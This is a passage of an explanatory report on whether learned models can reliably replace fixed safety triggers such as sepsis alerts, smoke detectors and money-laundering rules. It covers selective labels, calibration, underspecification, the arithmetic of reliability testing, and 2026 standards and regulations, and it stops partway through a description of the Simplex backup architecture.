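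Singh and Castillo turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program. Specialists checked random samples of its labels and explained the errors, and the researchers corrected the program until its labels matched the specialists'. They could then label 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi learned from. The fixed rule could supply trustworthy labels for a learned model because the law defines reoffending, whereas hospitals have no equally firm definition of sepsis.

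Sometimes nobody can establish the right label. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, for example, they cannot learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) found that models predicting recovery after cardiac arrest could perform about equally well on patients with known outcomes and still make drastically different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown. A test on the known outcomes gives no reason to prefer one of these models.

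### Selective labels

Labels are often missing because of an earlier decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime, so a model meant to predict those outcomes can learn only from the people whom judges released. Researchers call such data selective labels. Smart Check's past investigations and banks' past alerts are also examples.

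Selective labels can make a model less precise, and in some conditions they reverse its ranking, so that people at lower risk get higher scores. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors see 1,000 patients with an abnormal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and 1,000 with a normal one. In each group, 100 patients have a heart condition that doesn't show on the ECG. Another 200 patients in the abnormal group have a condition that does.

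Doctors send 90% of the abnormal group for a definitive test. In the normal group they test 90% of the patients with the hidden condition, because of worrying symptoms, and 10% of the rest. The results are:

| | Abnormal ECG | Normal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients who are ill | 30% | 10% |
| Patients tested | 900 | 180 |
| Share of tested patients who are ill | 30% | 50% |
| Share of untested patients who are ill | 30% | about 1% |

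A model given only the ECG and trained only on tested patients will predict higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one. That ranking is correct among tested patients, so a standard evaluation will confirm it, but it is backwards among untested patients, for whom a hospital might most want a warning.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in real data. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, to predict whether a patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.77. Among untested patients, the same models predicted deaths and other serious heart events within 30 days with AUROCs of 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

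Part of that fall could come from the change of outcome, since researchers cannot know which untested patients needed a stent. Another experiment makes it less likely that this explains the whole fall. Models trained only on kinds of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG kept AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 among the untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.31. So if the inputs lack the information needed to predict a label, a model trained on selected cases may learn a false pattern instead of learning nothing.

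Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam, though nobody has tested this. If caseworkers investigated some applicants with unremarkable files because of a detail that Smart Check never received, the model could have learned to treat unremarkable files as suspicious.

The problem can also grow after a model goes into use. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a lender, school or court that accepts only people whose score passes a cut-off and sees outcomes only for those it accepts. The old model's cut-off then determines the next model's training data. If a bank investigates only the customers its model flags, a money-laundering scheme that the model misses will stay unlabelled each time the bank retrains it. A fixed rule also leaves the cases it misses unlabelled, but this doesn't change the rule because it isn't trained on the data.

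### A cut-off carried over to a different base rate

Smart Check learned from a group in which about half the cases deserved investigation, and then screened ordinary applicants. Such a change in base rate does not have to affect the ranking, but it changes what every score means. If nothing else differs, the correction uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

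odds in use = odds from the model × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training)

Smart Check's cut-off of 0.56 corresponds to model odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. With base rates of 50% in training and 7% in use, the factor in brackets is 0.075. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of about 0.096, so the cut-off could correspond to a chance of only 9%.

A model is calibrated if its stated risks match what happens, so that about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the illness. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested whether newer models stay calibrated. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks already trained on millions of simulated tables. Given a table of past patients, they make predictions for new ones without any further fitting. On four clinical datasets, no model stayed calibrated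 when the share of patients who had the event changed. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores using local patients with known outcomes, largely corrected this with 500 patients.

Recalibrating a model on a small local sample can make its risk estimates less accurate. In one of Ebrahim's simulations, recalibration on 100 patients increased the average gap between predicted and true risk from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, because the sample was too small to estimate the correction well.

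A cut-off can also fail even when the population stays the same. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* reports that in two large American health surveys, neural networks kept a competitive AUROC, but their balanced accuracy collapsed once a cut-off turned their scores into decisions. Hospitals that use Epic's second sepsis model also need different cut-offs from one another to reach the same sensitivity.

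### Distribution shift and underspecification

A change in the base rate is one kind of distribution shift. The inputs can also change, as they did when the US Air Force's experimental missile finder was used with a different sensor and viewing angle. Conditions can shift over time too, as in Project Hertha, where the model caught far fewer money launderers when they used new schemes.

Choosing the model that does best on held-out data from the original source may not help when the inputs change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) compared 50 image-recognition models that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On the usual test, the models were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a spread of only about 0.1 percentage points.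 On pixelated versions of the images, their average fell to 19.7% and the spread grew to 2.4 points.

Distribution shift caused the fall from 76% to 20%. The wider spread shows underspecification, where many different models fit the training data and pass the usual test equally well. The original data did not determine how a model should treat pixelated images, so that depended on the seed. An engineer who picked the best of the 50 on the usual test would have learned little about which would perform best on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues found a comparable effect in models that predict kidney injury, where different versions raised alarms for different patients.

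Two devices built to the same written limit make the same errors unless one has a faulty part. Both may give a false alarm for burnt toast, for example, but an engineer can predict it.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) later extended the finding to claims that one model is better than another. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, they simulated comparisons of medical-imaging models whose scores varied by about 1% between seeds. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a six-point lead in accuracy could leave more than a 5% chance that the apparent winner was no better. A lead of about one point was unreliable no matter how many test cases there were, because extra cases don't remove the variation between seeds. They based the 1% figure on studies with a few hundred cases and expect the variation to be smaller with more data.

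### Updates that change behaviour without notice

Retraining a model can produce a different one of these equally good candidates. People who depend on the model may not know it has changed, just as Tesla owners cannot tell which network runs their wipers. Even a well-documented update can change individual decisions without changing the published accuracy.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained each of several models 100 times and compared the results on the same 10,000 cases. On simulated data with 500 training cases, the average accuracy of every kind of model was between 72.4% and 73.8%. The risks the models predicted for individuals varied much more, especially with neural networks.

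They count how often two retrained versions disagree about the same patient. Suppose a patient scores above the cut-off in 70 of the 100 versions and below it in 30. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of versions, 70 × 30 = 2,100 (42%) disagree, so that patient's alarm depends heavily on which version the hospital installs.

Miller and Blume also used records of heart attack patients to predict death within 30 days. Neural networks and logistic regression often did about equally well overall, but the neural networks' individual predictions were much less stable, particularly near the cut-off. Changing only the random elements of training could change a patient's estimated risk as much as using a new set of training data.

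Singh and Castillo found less disagreement among equally accurate models of reoffending than theory allows in the worst case. Their models were short lists of whole-number points, constrained so that a worsening indicator could never lower the score. Such limits leave less room for models to differ, which may explain the contrast with neural networks. Where the models still disagree, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the equally good models assigns. This suits decisions where the person should get the benefit of the doubt. A smoke alarm or sepsis alert would need to use the highest risk instead, which would cause more false alarms.

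An owner can detect such changes by running the old and new versions on the same past cases and listing every decision that differs. Average accuracy alone would not reveal them, because sensitivity would stay the same if an update removed 100 correct alarms and added 100 other correct ones.

### Do complex models beat simple ones?

These risks would be easier to accept if complex models reliably did much better. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 medical studies that compared logistic regression with methods such as random forests and neural networks, and found no performance benefit from the more complex methods. Logistic regression is itself a learned method, so the review tests the value of added complexity and doesn't show whether learned models beat fixed rules.

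The studies contained 282 comparisons. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be low in 145 of them, and in these the average difference between the methods was zero, with a margin of error that would move an AUROC of 0.75 to between about 0.71 and 0.78. In the other 137, complex methods did better by an amount that would raise 0.75 to about 0.81. These comparisons had weaknesses such as unclear validation or different inputs for the two methods, so much of the apparent advantage probably came from unfair tests. The review left out models that work on images, so its results don't cover cameras. Most of the studies (79%) did not check calibration.

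Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that no method is best everywhere and that better data would help more than more complex models. They cite a study in which random forests could need over 20 times as many positive cases per input as logistic regression, a serious drawback for triggers that look for rare events.

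Reviews of single conditions differ on whether machine learning predicts better than regression. For predicting when removing a clot after a stroke will not help the patient, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reports an average AUROC of 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for machine learning. The machine learning results ranged much more widely, from 0.65 to 0.98. For leaks after stomach cancer surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* found 0.85 for machine learning and 0.78 for regression. Only two machine learning studies contributed to that result, and the difference was not statistically significant.

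The evidence is stronger for the newest models, tabular foundation models. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets, and foundation models ranked in the top five on 88 of them, though simpler methods often did too. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that foundation models also led on most bank lending datasets. But *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) found that no neural or foundation model consistently beat boosted trees on one collection of intensive care records from many hospitals.

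The 2019 conclusion that complexity brings no benefit is therefore out of date for ranking, at least on many kinds of tabular data, but it holds up better for calibration. In Ebrahim's simulations, the best foundation model matched a careful form of logistic regression in 44 of 48 scenarios and beat it in the other four, which all had only 200 patients and rare events. For a trigger that fires when the predicted risk passes a cut-off, logistic regression will often be just as good and easier to check.

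### What the successful substitutions had in common

Four conditions recur among the substitutions that matched or beat the old trigger. They come from a few cases examined afterward, so they are worth checking for but are not proven to preserve reliability.

The developers whose substitutions did not lower reliability had quick feedback they could trust. Specialists in Palma confirmed each suspected case for BiAlert within hours, and the ACAS Xu researchers could look up the correct advice for any stored situation. Quick feedback was not enough for Tesla, which received drivers' wiper corrections immediately but could not be sure what they meant. Banks have neither quick nor trustworthy feedback, so Project Aurora's good results with simulated launderers may not carry over to real ones.

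The users also tested locally. Hospitals refit Epic's second model to their own patients, and it beat version 1 at every site in the comparison of four health systems. Refitting isn't always necessary. The Sepsis ImmunoScore used the same model at all seven of its test hospitals and still ranked patients reasonably well, but those hospitals couldn't have known that without a local test.

Learned triggers that clearly beat a rule usually had informative inputs that the rule ignored. The ImmunoScore includes two blood markers of infection, and Aurora's best model used the pattern of payments between accounts. BiAlert had 230 inputs, compared with four for SIRS. If the inputs stay the same, the review by Christodoulou and colleagues suggests that a more complex method may add little. The ACAS Xu networks are a different kind of success, because they were meant to reproduce the table in less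 memory.

Finally, the developers had something independent to check the model against. For ACAS Xu this was the full table, which the researchers used to find and fix the extra near collisions in their first set of small networks. Tesla's airbag system still has its crash sensors, which limit the harm a bad camera prediction can do, although the benefit remains unmeasured. Amsterdam tested Smart Check locally and with unusual care, but it lost its best comparison when it let the model replace the caseworkers' screening.

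BiAlert comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Its developers have tested it only in the hospital where they built it, so it is unknown how much of its advantage would carry over to another hospital.

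## How much testing a learned trigger needs

When a hospital tests a learned alert on its own patients, the number of cases it needs depends mostly on how often the alert is allowed to fail. Strict targets require thousands of real cases. Engineers worked out the arithmetic for reactors and aircraft decades ago, and it also applies to learned triggers, but these often violate its assumptions.

### Probability of failure on demand

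A demand is an occasion when a safety system ought to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it doesn't. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this measure suitable for systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. For a trigger, it equals one minus the sensitivity, if the count of missed cases includes those caused by broken parts.

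Functional-safety engineering, which deals with equipment that must act to prevent harm, divides this probability into four bands called safety integrity levels (SIL). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists level 1 as probabilities from one in 100 up to one in 10, with each higher level ten times stricter. Epic's first sepsis score missed 67% of cases at Michigan, so it would fall far short of level 1. Nobody designs sepsis alerts to these levels, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.

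The measure ignores false alarms, so a trigger that fired constantly would get a perfect score. A trigger therefore also needs a limit on how often it fires without cause.

### Counting trials without a failure

If a trigger fails on a proportion p of demands, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trigger that fails once in 1,000 demands therefore has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials, so passing them is weak evidence that a trigger fails less often than that. With the same failure rate, the chance of passing 2,995 trials is just under 5%.

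To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is at most p, a tester needs enough trials that a worse trigger would pass them all with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive the same bound and a simpler approximation. At 95% confidence, it comes to about 3/p trials. The table shows how many failure-free trials it takes to demonstrate the upper limit of each band:

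| Level | Upper limit on failures | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Testers at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, put its main computerised protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles in 2003 and missed none, but that record supports only a claim, at 95% confidence, that it would miss fewer than 28% of such missiles.

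A trigger has to be much better than its target failure rate to have a good chance of passing the test. One that fails once in 2,000 demands meets a target of one in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail about 28 times less often than the target allows. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, therefore recommends setting limits on the chances of accepting a bad system and of rejecting a good one before calculating the number of trials.

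Testers can also allow for some failures. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials if one of them fails, instead of 2,995 if none do. This matters for learned triggers because, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out, AI systems fail in operation, but some older methods covered only tests with no failures.

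### What breaks the calculation

The formula holds only if the trials resemble real use, the result of one trial doesn't affect the chance of failure in another, and the tester can recognise every failure. Nuclear engineers can nearly meet these conditions because they know which faults can occur in a reactor and roughly how often, the protection system resets after each shutdown, and the right response to every simulated emergency is to shut down.

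Existing test cases often have a different mix from real use. If a smoke detector has to recognise smouldering sofas but was tested mostly on burning paper, 2,995 successes are little evidence that it will detect a sofa fire. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests that labelling existing cases more precisely is easier than collecting new representative ones. Testers could then weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in real use, but weighting can't make up for kinds that are missing from the tests.

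Sensitivity is harder to test when the event is rare, because only real cases count as trials. About 7% of the hospital stays in the Michigan study involved sepsis, so 2,995 cases would take about 45,000 stays. If one bank customer in 1,000 launders money, the bank would have to investigate about three million customers to find as many cases. The false alarm rate is easier to test because harmless cases are plentiful. Testing Axelsson's limit of one false alarm in 100,000 harmless events would take about 300,000 harmless events, which a busy computer network may produce quickly.

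Dependent trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A camera recording 30 images a second takes under two minutes to produce 2,995, but if low sun hides an object in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by treating the software's probability of failing straight after another failure as a separate unknown.

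Wrong labels limit how low a failure rate a test can demonstrate. If 1% of the sepsis labels are wrong, a perfect alert will appear to fail about 30 times in 2,995 trials, and no number of extra trials will demonstrate a failure rate of one in 1,000. Sometimes the right answer can't be observed. When a car brakes and doesn't crash, nobody knows whether it would have crashed without braking. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how engineers can simulate what would have happened, though the answer then depends on the simulation.

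Salako and Muhammad also warn against records that count failures without separating false alarms from misses. They show that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be cautious. In their example, a monitor in a self-driving car makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. Its failure rate is 0.008%, but if only 200 of the decisions involved real danger, it missed 1% of the dangers.

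Retraining restarts the test count, because the new model may fail where the old one succeeded. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software. When engineers find a failure in nuclear protection software, they fix it and repeat the whole test. A developer can easily replay recorded cases on a new model, but cases that helped the developer find and fix faults no longer give independent evidence. Changing the cut-off usually restarts the count too, but lowering it restarts only the count of false alarms, because the trigger still catches every case it caught before.

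Salako and Muhammad note that some methods for carrying evidence over from an old version to a new one assume that the change is an improvement. That is hard to assume about retraining, since Miller and Blume found that retrained versions of a model could disagree about the same patient even when their accuracy was similar.

### Testing a fixed rule

Showing that a fixed rule works as written takes far fewer tests than evaluating a learned trigger. For example, the bank's rule raises an alert after three cash deposits of between €8,000 and €10,000 within 30 days. A tester can try deposits just inside and just outside each limit, two deposits instead of three, and a third deposit that arrives a day late. If inspecting the code confirms that it contains no other conditions, about a dozen tests are enough to show whether the software follows the rule.

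These tests are enough because the rule behaves the same way everywhere between its limits. A learned model usually has no such limits to test around, so its output may change in places nobody thought to check. Complicated rules, such as TCAS with its many exceptions, lose some of this advantage. Littlewood and Strigini argue that complexity causes the difficulty, so replacing software with hardware that does an equally complicated job does not remove it.

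The trial formula applies to a rule just as it does to a model when testing whether the rule's limits are right. To show that a smoke limit of 15% per metre catches 999 dangerous fires in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 dangerous fires. Checking that software applies a rule correctly doesn't show that the rule is right, and Robodebt's software could have passed every test of whether it divided by 26 correctly. Field data is easier to accumulate for a fixed rule because its limits stay the same. Every study of SIRS adds to the evidence on one rule, although patients differ between hospitals, whereas each refitted version of Epic's second sepsis model is a new trigger.

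### When failures must be extremely rare

Some functions need failure rates far below those in the table. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at that rate, one such system would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

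Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long it would take to test such software. If the software is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, the average wait for a single failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once would cut the wait to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years.

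Finding and fixing faults one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If all someone knows about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. Without other evidence, showing that a system will typically run for a billion hours without failing takes about a billion hours of testing.

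Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 1.3 years. A welfare model that scores one application at a time seems to meet the speed condition, since a computer can score thousands in seconds, but the tester also needs the right answer for each application, which takes an investigator much longer to find. For most learned triggers, the number of labeled cases will limit testing long before computing time does.

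### Prior evidence, proof and backups

One reply to these arguments is that testers usually know something about a trigger before they test it. Suppose they start out 90% sure that it never fails on the demands it will meet, and think that otherwise it fails once in 1,000 demands. By Bayes' rule, 747 trials without a failure raise their confidence to 95%, about a quarter of the 2,995 trials that the formula requires. If they start out only 50% sure, they need 2,943 trials, almost as many as the formula requires.

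Testers can rarely describe their prior beliefs in full. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applies conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of those beliefs, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. It then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the statement. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), this method could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount if engineers already had fairly high confidence in the cars.

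Littlewood and Strigini consider whether that confidence can come from a developer's record of success on every earlier project. If we start with no idea of the developer's success rate, n successes in a row give a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed, so after ten successes there is still a one in 12 chance of failure. The earlier projects must also resemble the new one, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Judging how much we can learn from one hospital's model about another's is at least as hard.

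Formal proof is another source of confidence, as with the properties that Reluplex proved for the ACAS Xu networks. But a proof covers a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating such work as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software contains no relevant fault. The 90% in the example above is a probability of this kind. They also complain that nobody records how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false, so there is little data for estimating it.

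A backup trigger that works in a different way can also reduce the testing needed. As with an airbag's two detectors, the probabilities of independent failures multiply, so two triggers that each miss one demand in 1,000 would both miss the same demand only once in a million. Testers could check each trigger with 2,995 trials, whereas testing the pair directly would take about three million.

It is difficult to show that separate versions fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. Two sepsis models could likewise both fail on a patient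 with unusual symptoms.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats complex and simple systems differently. In its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR accepts no reliability claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based safety system. Without a sufficiently robust justification, the claim should be no better than about three failures in ten. Where the risk must be lower, ONR currently expects a simple hardware backup, because it regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question. Sizewell B needed a combined figure of one in ten million, and its justification relied on such a backup.

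Littlewood and Strigini reject a single limit for all software. They note that faster computers now make very large simulated tests possible, but it is then uncertain whether the simulator and the automatic judge of each result can be trusted. ONR allows for a stricter claim if software engineering improves. For learned triggers, its approach supports keeping the old rule as a backup if the rule is simple and uses different measurements.

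### From a safety target to a neural network

Designers also need to know how accurate a trigger's model must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works out the required accuracy for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. A neural network detects No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The pilots are still supposed to spot the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as a minor hazard, which may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides that allowance among the possible causes and limits the sign detector to two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

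The detector doesn't rely on a single image. It examines 12 in a row and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it misses a sign only if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of:

(number of ways to choose k images from 12) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ

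When m is 0.1, this comes to about 0.5 in 10,000, well inside the limit, which is reached when m is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss no more than 10% of images, a modest requirement compared with the target for the whole detector.

To check that figure, the test must be large enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.124. Pai allows a measurement error of half the gap, 0.012, and a chance of one in 1,000 of exceeding it. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors, then gives:

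n ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 independent images

Pai notes that this is a pessimistic figure. The usual normal approximation would give about 6,800.

The independence assumption is weak because the 12 images show the same sign in the same light, about a tenth of a second apart. If glare hid the sign in all 12 images on one approach in 1,000, and the network missed 10% of images independently on the other approaches, its overall miss rate per image would rise only from 10% to 10.1%. A test of 26,393 images could hardly detect that change, but the detector would miss more than ten signs in 10,000, over five times the limit.

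Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and says the method can set requirements but cannot verify that a system meets them. Pai also argues that the requirements are the tolerable worst case because the calculation treats the network's errors as random. In the glare example, however, a network could meet the 10% requirement and still miss too many signs. The detector needs testing on whole approaches, each with a different sign or in different conditions. By the trial formula, showing a miss rate of at most two in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take 14,978 approaches without a miss.

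That test would cover only missed signs. Pai's calculation leaves out false detections, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

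## Criteria for letting a learned model replace a rule

A learned trigger can pass a well-designed test and still be a bad replacement for a rule, for example if the rule also guarded against something the test left out. Standards bodies and regulators have begun to set conditions for using learned models in safety functions, and engineers have designs that limit the harm a bad model can do. Most of these conditions were still advice or drafts in December 2026. The main binding ones, in the European Union's AI Act, start to apply in December 2027.

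### The rules and standards in late 2026

| Document | Covers | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems, mainly in industry | No, though contracts and regulators often rely on it | In use |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in such systems | No | Published in 2024; successor in preparation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | No | Published in 2024 |
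| EASA concept paper | Machine learning in aviation | No | Issue 2 published in 2024; issue 3 proposed in June 2026 |
| EASA specifications | AI in aviation | Not yet | Proposed in November 2025 |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Learned software in US medical devices | No, but a plan that the FDA has authorised is | Final |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Listed uses, and safety components of some products | Yes | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

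IEC 61508 defines the safety integrity levels. A developer sets a safety function's level by how much it must reduce risk, then writes a specification and builds the software with techniques that the standard rates for that level. The 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at levels 2 to 4. This entry concerns software that uses AI to correct faults, and a developer can still use such a technique after justifying it to the assessor, so it is not the ban on AI that people sometimes take it for. The larger obstacle is that a learned trigger has no full written specification to check the software against.

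ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, is a technical report from a joint committee of the two main international standards bodies. It lists the missing specification, limited test coverage and drift among the difficulties of checking AI. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. In the second case, for example, a learned program might move a robot arm while a fixed rule stops the arm whenever someone crosses a light beam. Technical reports contain advice, not requirements, but the committee is preparing a successor whose first part is titled "Requirements". The comment period on a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

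For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 supplements older standards on faulty parts and on hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. Under this voluntary specification, developers should derive requirements for the AI from the safety needs of the whole car, control the quality of the data, and present evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

In a concept paper giving detailed guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts that the "AI black box" may "not always be opened to a sufficient extent". If an applicant can't fully explain a model or show that it learned properly, EASA suggests monitoring the model's output and switching to a traditional backup when necessary. The backup may have to be independent of the model, and the applicant must still complete the ordinary safety assessment.

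These recommendations are not yet law. EASA (2026) describes the specifications it proposed in November 2025 as a response to the AI Act. The proposed third issue of its concept paper also covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention, and EASA took comments on it until August 2026. Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324, for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG 114* page listed it as a draft due by the end of 2026.

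In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is slow for a model that its maker wants to refit regularly. Congress therefore allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. The plan describes the future updates, the data and tests to be used, and the results that each update must achieve. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains these plans.

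Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed updates without a new application, but it must follow the plan exactly, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. For example, a plan might let the maker of a sepsis alert refit the model's weights each year, as long as the new version catches at least 80% of a locked set of 1,000 cases. Adding a new blood marker would fall outside that plan and need a new application.

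The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, suitable data, documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as deciding who gets essential public benefits, or because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under EU safety law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the current start dates for these requirements, which are 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products.

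The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which set those dates, also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency doesn't count unless its failure would be dangerous. In a lift, for example, the definition would cover a model that decides whether the doors can close safely, but normally not one that predicts which floor will call next.

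The Act's direct requirements would still not apply to many of the triggers in the earlier cases. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the August 2028 date covers only products on one of the Act's two lists of product laws. Cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery are on the other list, so the requirements apply to their manufacturers only through each sector's own rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to add the requirements to the machinery rules. The Act does not cover weapons with an exclusively military purpose, and the main American policy on them is Directive 3000.09.

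A hand-written rule is not an AI system under the Act. As with SR 26-2, the American banking guidance, an organisation takes on new duties when it replaces a poor rule with a model but not when it keeps the rule. The Act also doesn't require a comparison with the old rule, so a provider could meet its requirements with a model that is worse.

### A rule as a floor or a ceiling

The simplest way to limit a learned trigger is to keep fixed rules that can override it. A floor raises the alarm whenever its condition is met, whatever the model's output. A ceiling blocks the model's alarms unless a measurement has passed some minimum.

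Suppose a learned smoke detector replaces one that sounds when smoke blocks 15% of light per metre. Its designers add two fixed limits, so that it always sounds at 30% or above and never sounds below 8%. The model decides only between those limits. It can ignore burnt toast at 18%, which would have set off the old detector, and respond to a burning sofa at 10%, sooner than the old detector would have. An auditor can test both limits with smoke of known density, without understanding the model.

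The delay caused by a model's mistake is easy to calculate. If the smoke reading doubles every 40 seconds, a model that misses a real fire delays the alarm by at most 40 seconds compared with the old rule. In a slow, smouldering fire whose reading doubles every ten minutes, the delay could be ten minutes. Designers can reduce the delay by lowering the floor to 20%, but burnt toast will then set off the alarm more often.

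### The Simplex architecture

When a system acts continuously, designers can let a simple controller take over before the learned one does harm. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by Lui Sha, describes this design, called the Simplex architecture, which Sha helped develop in the 1990s. The architecture has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that chooses between them.

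Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and the simple controller can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. The system repeats these steps every half second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as accelerating at 2 metres per second squared.
2. The decision module calculates where the car would be after half a second of that command. It would have travelled 10.25 metres and be moving at 21 metres per second.
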